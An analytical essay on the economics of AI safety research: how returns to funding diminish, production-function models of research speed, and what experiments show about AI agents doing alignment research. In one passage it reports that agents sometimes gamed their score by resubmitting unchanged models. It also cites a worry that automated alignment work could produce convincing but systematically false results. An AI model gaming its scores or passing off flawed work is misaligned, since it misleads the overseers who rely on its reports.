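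Cotton-Barratt tried this out in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has difficulty 1, and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 1.05^99, or about 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, but that is the sum of only the first 99. All 100 come to about 2,610:

1 + 1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05^99 = (1.05^100 − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 2,610

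The slip doesn't affect his other results. Since every problem is worth the same, optimal selection and easiest-first are the same rule here.

| Resources spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling from 100 to 1,600 units solves 13 or 14 more. The pattern is weaker near the start, where going from 25 to 50 units solves only 9 more. The curve stops at 2,610 units because no problems remain.

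Working in parallel is much slower at first, because 100 units provide one unit of work on each problem, which solves only the easiest. Later doublings solve 15, 17, 18 and 22 problems, so returns fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt reports that the marginal return falls by a factor of about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

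The difference arises because each solved problem frees effort for those that remain. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is mostly an artefact, because in real fields the list of questions tends to grow as people work on them. That seems right for AI safety, where new kinds of system keep raising new questions. His example is also a hard test for the law, because its problems span only two orders of magnitude in difficulty.

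Naive selection is sometimes the best policy. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on dividing computing power among questions for an AI model, finds that taking turns among the unsolved questions is best when nothing distinguishes them. If the success rates are known beforehand and the budget is fixed, the best policy gives the most attempts to questions of intermediate difficulty and none to the hardest. A funder who could tell which safety problems were hopeless would divide money the same way. Most funders have some idea which problems are hopeless, so real selection probably falls between the two columns of the table.

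The assumption about benefits is harder to defend for AI safety. If a problem's benefit were proportional to its difficulty, every problem would offer the same return per unit of effort and total returns would be linear. If the easiest problems were also the most valuable, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically. Many researchers suspect that the hard central problems in safety matter more than all the others. For cases where one discovery dominates, Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model or combining the two models.

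The same kind of correlation can make it misleading to multiply averages. In an example from finm, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being solved in an hour, while the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. (The post gives the $500 and $250 figures as ten times higher, but the error doesn't affect its argument.) The true value is less than $1, because the puzzle with the large prize is the one that is unlikely to be solved.

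### Evidence from other fields

Cotton-Barratt then looked for the law in real data and found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already proposed it in *Scientific Progress* in 1978. Rescher had argued in the opposite direction, starting from the observation that first-rate discoveries accumulate steadily while the resources for science grow exponentially. If resources are R = R₀e^(gt), then ln R = ln R₀ + gt, so progress proportional to ln R increases linearly with time.

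Cotton-Barratt adds that American drug approvals have also risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. He accepts that the shrinking supply of easy discoveries may be only part of the reason. His other example is the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. If what producers learn grows as the logarithm of production, each doubling brings the same number of improvements. If each improvement also cuts costs by the same proportion, a product that starts at $100 might fall to $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. On this view, the same cause explains both Moore's law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips, and the slow progress in new drugs.

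He also shows how such data could set the scale of the curve. Suppose funding for medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 percent increase in funding then adds 0.6 months, and a doubling, which takes about 23 years at that rate, adds about 14 months. A model of AI safety would need a comparable measure of progress, and the field has not agreed on one.

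The straight lines are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Many things grow steadily for reasons unrelated to research. If historians or prize committees pick about the same number of discoveries as "first-rate" each year, the count will rise in a straight line whatever the resources. Curves other than the logarithm can also look straight. If progress followed the square root of resources and resources grew by 3 percent a year, progress would grow by about 1.5 percent a year. Over 20 years, it would depart from a straight line by only about 1 percent, which is too little to notice in a count of drugs or discoveries.

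Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this more directly with data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He compared growth in the number of first-rate contributors with growth in total manpower. The logarithm fitted both subjects except in their early phases, where a square root seemed to fit better. Even in the later phases the relation fluctuated widely, which he took as a sign that scientific progress comes in cycles. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, returns to mathematics were constant or increasing.

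AI safety is a young field, so a square root may be a better model than a logarithm, if these results carry over to it at all. The choice makes a moderate difference. If a field with 3,600 researcher-years behind it added 10 percent more, its total progress would rise by 4.9 percent under a square root and by 2.7 percent under a logarithm that starts from zero progress at 100 researcher-years.

Whether returns to research look logarithmic can depend more on the unit of progress than on the data. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes soybean yields that grew by about 1 percent a year while crop research increased between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure. It measures progress in percentage gains, which makes returns to research logarithmic, but the same yields measured in bushels per acre follow a power law. For example, if research grew tenfold over 40 years of 1 percent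 growth, yields would rise by about half, making them roughly proportional to research to the power 0.17.

Progress on AI safety has the same ambiguity. If each advance halves the rate at which a system does something dangerous, and advances arrive at a steady pace, then the number of advances grows steadily but each one prevents half as many accidents as the one before.

### Other shapes

Dalton, at the Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed choosing a returns function that fits the evidence, never falls as funding rises, gives each extra dollar slightly less effect than the last, and is simple to use. The logarithm does well on the last three criteria, but there is little evidence for judging the first. Several other curves do about as well, and each is right under some condition.

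The closest rival is the isoelastic curve, in which marginal value falls by the same percentage for every 1 percent increase in spending. It follows from a field where the quality of opportunities has a Pareto distribution. Let q be the benefit per dollar, and suppose that the opportunities at least as good as q can absorb an amount of money E:

E = k q^(−α)

A funder who takes the best opportunities first will have reached quality q after spending E. Turning the equation round gives marginal value as a function of spending:

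q = (E/k)^(−1/α)

If α is greater than 1, total benefit grows as a power of spending, with exponent 1 − 1/α. If α equals 1, marginal value is k/E and total benefit grows as the logarithm of spending, so the logarithm is one member of this family. In the example of 100 problems, all those up to difficulty d cost about 21d − 20 in total and have a quality of at least q = 1/d. For large d, their total cost is therefore proportional to 1/q, which is the case α = 1.

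Karnofsky's rule of thumb, that ten times the money accomplishes about twice as much, corresponds to a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.4. A Pareto distribution makes most sense when there are very many mediocre ways to spend money and a few excellent ones, which may describe grant applications better than scientific problems.

Returns may also be close to linear for a while. A 2016 essay by Michael Dickens (listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Diminishing returns* page) argued that existential risk work showed no detectable diminishing returns. That was plausible when Farquhar's total for AI safety was $6.56 million, since a field that small may leave many good projects unfunded. It is less plausible for a field expected to receive more than $1 billion in a year.

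An S-curve, on which returns rise before they fall, is appropriate when researchers know fairly well how much work a problem needs. Suppose the best guess is 10,000 researcher-years and the true figure is probably within a factor of three of that (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Successive doublings from 1,000 to 64,000 researcher-years then add about 5, 13, 22, 25, 19 and 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A logarithmic model that gave each doubling 16 points would overrate the first doubling threefold and underrate the middle ones. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve for the chance that advanced AI goes well.

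If the difficulty were known exactly, the curve would be a single step, and effort that stopped short of it would be wasted. Such all-or-nothing projects seem to be an exception to diminishing returns, but less so when the effort they require is uncertain. A reader of *Concave and convex altruism* observed that expected returns diminish again when nobody knows where the step is. Cotton-Barratt's box is the extreme case, in which ignorance of the difficulty makes expected returns logarithmic.

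In his reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt noted that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often makes the solution come sooner rather than determining whether it is ever found. He expects the main exceptions to be problems that must be solved by a particular date. Safety research that must be ready before dangerous systems arrive is one such exception, but because that date is uncertain, the expected benefit still rises gradually with extra work instead of jumping at a single point.

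The choice of curve matters a lot when a field grows quickly. Manifund's total for 2025 is more than 80 times Farquhar's for 2016, although the two count different things. The table shows how an 80-fold increase would change the value of another dollar if the same curve held throughout.

| Curve | Condition | Value of another dollar after an 80-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Good projects are plentiful | Unchanged |
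| Square root | A young field, if nineteenth-century science is a guide | About 1/9 |
| Power of 0.30 | Pareto-distributed opportunities with α of about 1.4 | About 1/21 |
| Logarithm | Difficulty unknown over several orders of magnitude, or α = 1 | 1/80 |
| S-curve | Difficulty known within a small factor | Higher or lower, depending on the starting point |
| Single step | Difficulty known exactly | Zero unless the dollar completes the solution |

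A funder who used the square root instead of the logarithm would value another dollar about nine times as highly, relative to a dollar in the earlier period. This difference is larger than the one between boxes of three and six orders of magnitude, so for this purpose uncertainty about the form of the curve matters more than uncertainty about its parameters.

### How much tractability can vary

Effective altruists often compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, where tractability is the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Users enter the same number in risk calculators that take a percentage per doubling. Some people conclude from logarithmic returns that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of no more than about 100.

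In this argument, doubling the resources spent on a problem typically solves 10 percent of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources, for the same progress. Few problems that people seriously work on seem that hopeless. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and problems that easy seldom stay unsolved for long. Nearly all problems should therefore fall between 1 percent and 100 percent per doubling.

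The argument holds up well within the box model, and the range may even be wider than necessary. If no effort has failed yet, difficulty spread over one order of magnitude gives a 30 percent chance of success per doubling, and a spread of ten orders gives 3 percent. A 1 percent chance would require a spread of about 30 orders of magnitude, and few people are so uncertain about a research problem that they think it could be 2^100 times as hard as their lowest estimate.

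But this assumes that present effort is already within the range where a solution might be found. If every possible solution takes at least 100,000 researcher-years, the next two doublings from 3,600 achieve nothing. The S-curve has a similar region. In the example with a best guess of 10,000 researcher-years, going from 125 to 250 adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds about 25, so the problem is more than 600 times as tractable at the higher level of effort. Doubt about whether a solution exists can also widen the range of tractability, since a 1 percent chance that the problem is solvable divides its tractability by 100.

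Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for problems on which people have made a serious start and whose difficulty is still very uncertain. The assumption doesn't apply to problems that might be impossible, or to projects with a large known minimum cost. These exceptions matter in AI safety, where some researchers doubt that anyone has a promising plan for the hardest part.

Even if the claim is true, a hundredfold range is too wide to settle the choice between technical research and strategy research. Judging by the headcounts, there were roughly four technical researchers for every strategy researcher. If accumulated effort has the same ratio, and the two fields are equally tractable and equally valuable to solve fully, then under logarithmic returns an extra researcher-year in strategy is worth four times as much as one in technical research. But if technical research were five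 times as tractable, the extra researcher-year would be worth more there.

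## How more researchers, and AI systems, change the speed of progress

If progress depends only on total effort, 100 people working for one year achieve as much as ten people working for ten years. For a problem with a deadline, the two are very different. The larger team may finish sooner, but its members are more likely to get in one another's way. Economists who study long-run growth have a standard formula that allows for this, the idea production function:

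dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. L is labour, here the number of researchers working at one time. The constant θ sets the general level of productivity.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Doubling their number multiplies the speed by 2^0.5 = 1.41 if λ is 0.5, and by 2^0.75 = 1.68 if λ is 0.75. To double the speed, a field would need four times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and about 2.5 times as many if λ is 0.75.

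The exponent φ describes how past findings affect the difficulty of making new ones. If φ is positive, past findings make new ones easier, as when somebody invents a better instrument. If φ is negative, new findings get harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

With λ at 0.5, φ at 0 and θ at 1, 100 people working for one year produce 10 units of knowledge, while ten people working for ten years produce 31.6. Both teams use 100 researcher-years. A funder who squeezes the same effort into less time therefore gets less knowledge from it, and a model that records only total effort can't represent that loss.

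The formula also implies that one more researcher raises the speed of progress by a fraction λ/L. With L at 620 technical staff, that is 0.08 percent if λ is 0.5 and 0.16 percent if λ is 1. Models that multiply extra researchers by average output therefore assume, explicitly or not, that λ is 1.

Some of the curves relating progress to total effort are special cases of this model. When λ is 1, progress is proportional to total effort if φ is 0, and to the square root of total effort if φ is −1. A logarithmic curve requires research to get exponentially harder as knowledge grows, which no fixed φ can produce.

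### What other fields suggest about the exponents

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology in a field divided by the effective number of researchers. Research productivity fell in almost every field studied. Doubling computer chip density on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

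The 2017 working paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. In the notation above, β is 1 − φ.

| | Change in research productivity per year | β | φ, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 (first measure of research) | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
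| Cotton, 1969–2009 (second measure of research) | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| US listed firms, by sales, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

An economy whose technology has doubled needs about 11 times (2^3.4) as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate if β is 3.4, but only 15 percent more if β is 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the technology improved by about 35 percent a year, not because each improvement made the next one much harder.

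The last column depends on setting λ to 1. Researchers and knowledge have grown together for decades, so the data mostly show the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this as a reason λ is hard to estimate for a whole economy. If λ were 0.5, β for the US economy would be 1.7 and φ would be −0.7.

Applying any of these numbers to AI safety requires a large assumption, and they vary so much that the choice of comparison largely determines the result. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce. If technical staff kept growing by 21 percent a year and λ were 1, safety knowledge would grow by about 6 percent a year with the β of the US economy. With the β of computer chips, it would multiply by 2.6 every year.

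Another obstacle is that AI safety has no agreed unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues gave no β even for medical research, where progress can be measured in years of life saved, because β would depend on the unit chosen.

AI safety is also younger than any of these fields. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. If young fields often go through such a phase, φ for AI safety may be higher now than most of the table suggests, and may drop later. In the formula, knowledge can only accumulate, but a safety method can become useless when companies change how they build their systems.

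Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes even the original finding, suggesting that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Measures based on productivity or sales can't easily distinguish these explanations, since an invention that nobody uses raises neither productivity nor sales.

### Work that more people cannot hurry

In the idea production function, a large enough workforce can reach any speed of progress as long as λ is above zero. Some safety researchers think this is wrong for the work that matters most, because much of it has to be done one step after another.

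The forum post *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join them. Twenty people would finish everything in 50 years and 40 people in 25 years, but 400 people would still need 25 years because of the four long projects.

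The post uses the model to argue against a common defence of research that advances both safety and capabilities, the claim that it helps safety more. If AGI is 26 years away, the four long projects have one year to spare. A discovery that saved 500 researcher-years of the parallel work but brought AGI two years closer would leave them one year short. Calendar time is the scarce resource in this model, so the discovery would hurt safety even though it completes half the work and looks excellent by the usual accounting.

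Others in related discussions disagreed, arguing that AI safety is a young field with many directions to explore. Most may lead nowhere, but researchers have to try them to find out which. If each direction has a 5 percent chance of being right, ten researchers working on different directions have a 40 percent chance that at least one of them has picked a right one, and 100 researchers have a 99 percent chance. Adding researchers helps a great deal in this case, even if they can't speed up each other's work.

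Both views fit into one calculation. Suppose every research direction takes ten years plus a random time, exponentially distributed with an average of 20 years, to produce a solution. If N researchers work on separate directions, the expected wait for the first solution is 10 + 20/N years. That is 30 years for one researcher, 12 for ten and 10.2 for 100, so the first nine extra researchers save 18 years and the next 90 save less than two. The disagreement therefore depends on how long the minimum time is and how close the field's expected wait already is to it, and nobody has measured either.

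Even serial work can go a little faster. The forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggests relieving theorists of chores such as cooking, and finding experts to answer questions the theorists would otherwise have to research. The gains are limited by how much time these tasks take. If looking things up takes 30 percent of a theorist's time, eliminating it makes the work 1.43 times as fast.

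Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a general ceiling on how many researchers can be put to use at once. For example, no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. In the notation above, he would replace L with min(L, B), where B is the largest research workforce that current tools for dividing and coordinating work can put to use. Better tools, such as software that lets many AI agents share a project, raise B.

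Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the ceiling is a weak argument against hiring a few hundred more people, but a much stronger one against extrapolating to millions of AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a milder version of the ceiling, in which λ falls as the workforce grows because the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel are done first. Cook and Corlouer's model of research and influence also has a parameter for how well research parallelises.

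### Compute and human judgement as bottlenecks

Technical researchers need compute to train and test systems, and AI agents now do some of the research themselves. A modeller can combine such inputs into one quantity, effective research effort E, which then takes the place of L in the idea production function. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

E = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

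L is labour, human or artificial, C is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. How easily one input can replace the other depends on ρ, which economists usually convert to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs work only in fixed proportions when σ is 0, like drivers and lorries, and either can fully replace the other when σ is infinite.

The table gives the effect of adding labour while compute stays the same. Both inputs have equal weight, and effort starts at 1.

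| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 |

If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total effort. With σ at 0.5, effort never exceeds 2, however much labour is added. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, once AI systems do all AI research and development, efficiency gains at their current pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold. With σ at 0.5 and λ at 0.75, that increase would make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

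No good estimate of σ exists for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and call the findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of each input. As an easier alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Funders of AI safety could ask their grantees the same questions. If most answered that either increase alone would do little but both together would do a lot, σ would be low, and a grant that paid only for salaries would achieve little.

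Human judgement can limit progress in the same way as compute. Suppose a project needs nine weeks for experiments and one week to decide what they mean. AI agents that did the experiments instantly would make the project at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses this limit for research as a whole. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, humans become the limiting factor and growth slows, even while productivity on the automated tasks rises rapidly.

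A shortage of judgement can slow the work and, worse, lead researchers to accept false results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. The idea production function counts such work as growth in A. A modeller who suspects this problem should subtract an amount for false results as well as lowering the speed.

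### Whether AI research speeds itself up

More AI labour may lead to better AI systems, which supply still more labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the simplest model of this loop. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute c, and A is the efficiency of their algorithms, the labour input is cA. Putting cA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ+φ)

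The growth rate of A rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ/β is greater than 1. In the table of other fields, computer chips are the only case with a positive β that meets this condition when λ is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the loop in which AI systems do only part of the research. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models. They assumed that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. They estimated from Epoch's data that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains its own acceleration if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15 percent.

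They estimate the actual gain at around 9 percent per point. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive. Those models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when measured gains were close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, 4.5 points raise effort by about half, which is too little.

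This comparison is rough, and its errors are not all in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain for engineers overstates the gain in total research effort, which also includes compute. A twofold gain would lower the result to about 4 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The authors therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

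Progress in AI capabilities can feed on itself by creating more AI researchers. Safety research isn't part of this loop in the same way, because a better method for preventing deception, for example, doesn't itself create more AI researchers. In a model of safety progress, AI labour therefore comes mostly from outside safety research, at a rate that depends on progress in capabilities and on the amount of frontier compute that companies give to safety.

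### Two tests of AI researchers

Two experiments in 2026 give some idea of what that labour can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

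The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities. They also barred the agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model and hid one benchmark from them. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

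For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding the cost of chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

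Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. A more informative comparison used 60 further runs, half starting from a human idea and half from one the agents chose. Both groups did about equally well, so human direction had no measurable benefit for this kind of problem.

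The experiment also bears on λ. Of the agents' methods, 98 percent on sycophancy and 95 percent on power-seeking used the same basic technique, so adding more agents of the same kind might mainly duplicate one another's work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the agents achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3 percent. This result comes from a single run, but it fits Trammell's point that coordination tools limit how much labour a project can use.

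Cheating was rare and mostly harmless. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research that has no automatic score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model fees and further credit for chips to answer each question and write a paper. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

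They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they failed to judge what would count as an answer. They relied on small or artificial datasets that couldn't settle the question. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

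Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. In terms of the CES function, another $3,000 would have added almost no effort, because the missing input was judgement. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. A second system, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the result could change quickly.

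### What this means for headcounts

A model whose only input is the number of human researchers now leaves out the work of AI agents, which is cheap and growing. A million dollars buys five researcher-years at $200,000 each. At $4 an hour, it buys 250,000 agent-hours, or 125 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, not counting the cost of chips. How much this omission matters depends on the task. For reducing a bad behaviour that benchmarks already measure, Chen's results suggest that an agent-hour may be worth as much as a human hour, in which case a headcount would understate the field's effort many times over. For open-ended questions, Kirgis's results suggest that an agent-hour is worth little without a person to direct and judge the work, so a million dollars may still buy the equivalent of only about five researcher-years.

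A modeller could therefore split technical research into work on measurable failures and work on open-ended problems. In a field of 100 people, 60 might do the first and 40 the second. If AI agents take over all the measurable work and the 60 people move across, labour on the open-ended problems rises by a factor of 2.5. Progress there becomes 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5, or twice as fast if λ is 0.75. These figures assume that the 60 are as good at the new work as the 40, which is optimistic. If safety requires progress on both kinds of problem, the whole field is limited to this modest acceleration, however quickly the agents work through the measurable part.

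More AI labour can raise or lower the marginal value of a human researcher, depending on σ. With AI labour in place of compute in the CES function, and existing knowledge held fixed, it raises that value if σ is below 1/(1 − λ) and lowers it if σ is above that threshold, which is 2 when λ is 0.5. For that λ, with equal weights and equal starting amounts of human and AI labour, increasing AI labour 100-fold makes an extra human 2.8 times as valuable if σ is 0.5, but only a seventh as valuable if AI systems and humans are perfect substitutes.

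In Chen's 60 runs, AI systems appear to substitute for researchers, while in Kirgis's two papers they appear to complement them. A funder who believes both findings should pay people to choose the problems, build the benchmarks and judge the results, and should increasingly leave the search for training methods to AI systems. Neither experiment included strategy research. Because that work has no automatic scorer, the number of people doing it is probably still a reasonable measure of effort for now.

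## From research progress to lower existential risk

Faster research is worth funding only if it lowers existential risk. A careful model would estimate how far extra progress raises the chance of solving the safety problem in time, and how much solving it would lower the risk. Most calculators replace both estimates with a single guess at the share of the risk that the field would avert by doubling its effort.

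### The per-doubling shortcut

Let p be the total existential risk from AI, f the fraction of that risk that a doubling of safety effort would avert, and N the field's total effort. If returns are logarithmic, raising effort from N to a larger amount E averts:

p f log₂(E/N)

The slope of this curve at N gives the risk averted by one more unit of effort:

p f / (N ln 2)

Suppose p is 10 percent, f is 10 percent and N is 15,000 researcher-years. Doubling the effort would avert a tenth of the 10 percent risk, or one percentage point. One more researcher-year would lower the risk by 0.01 / (15,000 × 0.693), or about one in a million. If a million dollars buys five researcher-years, it would lower the risk by about five in a million, half as much as the million-dollar grant in the earlier example.

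A user who entered the field's current staff of about 1,100 as N would get a risk reduction of 13 in a million, which is about 14 times too high for a single researcher-year. One more person would avert about that much risk by working for 13.6 years, the time a field of 1,100 people takes to supply 15,000 researcher-years.

N also has to include future work, because the outcome depends on all the research finished before dangerous systems arrive. If the workforce has always grown by 21 percent a year and reached the 1,109 people in McAleese's count in 2025, the field had done about 6,400 researcher-years of work by the end of that year and, at the same rate, will reach 15,000 around 2030. Setting N to 6,400 instead of 15,000 would more than double the estimated value of another researcher-year, but 6,400 would be correct only if everyone else were about to stop doing research.

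The formula subtracts the same number of percentage points from the risk at every doubling, so with these inputs ten doublings would remove all of it. If each doubling instead removed a tenth of the remaining risk, ten doublings would leave about a third of the original risk. For a single researcher-year, the estimated risk reduction differs by only 5 percent between the two versions.

### Three calculators

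Cotton-Barratt's calculator, which the Global Priorities Project hosted on its website, measures N in people. Users enter the research community's size when risky systems arrive and estimate p, taking all the expected safety work into account. One user complained that he had exchanged one confusing probability for two others. The collaborator who presented the tool agreed that the inputs were hard to estimate, but found them much easier to intuit than the final answer.

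Another user objected that early work is worth the most per person, so the community's eventual size is a poor guide. The calculator's makers guessed that accounting for this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a community that ends up larger was probably larger along the way too. They conceded that the tool leaves out both how early researchers steer a field and work that people must do in sequence.

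They suggested comparing the result with a benchmark of a one in ten billion chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so someone whose career has a much smaller chance than the benchmark can probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere. The example's figure of one in a million per researcher-year is 10,000 times the benchmark. But most safety projects with any plausible effect would also exceed it, so it is little help in choosing between them.

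In 2022, Jordan Taylor made a table of the expected value of a safety career under various opinions about AI and the future. Taylor divided the safety field's chance of averting disaster by the expected number of people in the field, which gives the average contribution per person. A reader pointed out that the marginal contribution of one more person should be smaller, since 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have.

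In response, Taylor added a correction that makes each extra person's contribution shrink exponentially as the field grows. The user sets the rate of decline by estimating the chance of averting disaster if the field were half its size. For example, suppose 1,000 people have a 10 percent chance of averting disaster and 500 people would have a 7 percent chance. The average contribution is 100 in a million, but the next person adds only 38 in a million. A logarithmic curve fitted to the same two points gives 43 in a million for the next person. The difference widens as the field grows. At 2,000 people, the next person adds 7 in a million under Taylor's correction and 22 in a million under the logarithmic curve.

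Taylor concluded that a safety career looks unimportant only to someone with an unusual combination of confident beliefs: that the field will be well staffed, that its work will almost certainly be useless, and that humanity will die out soon anyway. This conclusion depends heavily on how much Taylor values the long-term future, because with enough future people at stake, even a tiny chance of success has a large expected value. The same reasoning applies to work on engineered pandemics, and Taylor agreed with a reader that the table can't be used to choose between the two.

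Hazem has disowned the figures in his 2026 calculator, but its structure is still useful. It applies the per-doubling shortcut to someone starting a career, then adjusts for inexperience and replaceability. A graduate who works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives, at 30 percent of average productivity for the first two years and 70 percent after that, supplies about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years. If there is a 30 percent chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, the counterfactual contribution is about half a researcher-year. With p at 10 percent, N at 15,000 and his default of 5 percent for f, this reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by about one in four million.

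Hazem says he is least confident about f. He found no empirical measurement of it and writes that the choice of f largely determines whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. He took his default from a forum comment that suggested 5 to 10 percent. This seems to be a comment on Taylor's table in which the commenter introduced the range with an "if" and gave no evidence for it. Hazem defines f per doubling of cumulative research in his post, but in the discussion below the post he describes f as 7 percent per doubling of staff.

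All three calculators treat safety work as a single activity, so a funder comparing technical research with strategy research would need a separate f and N for each.

### Where f could come from

One possible source is the spread of a problem's difficulty. If difficulty is log-uniform, each doubling adds a fixed amount D to the chance of solving the problem: about 10 percentage points if difficulty spans three orders of magnitude and 5 if it spans six. To turn D into f, a modeller also needs P, the chance that N units of effort are enough, and h, the share of the risk that a solution would remove. If the risk without a solution is R, the expected risk is R(1 − hP), and a doubling lowers it by RhD. Dividing the reduction by the expected risk gives:

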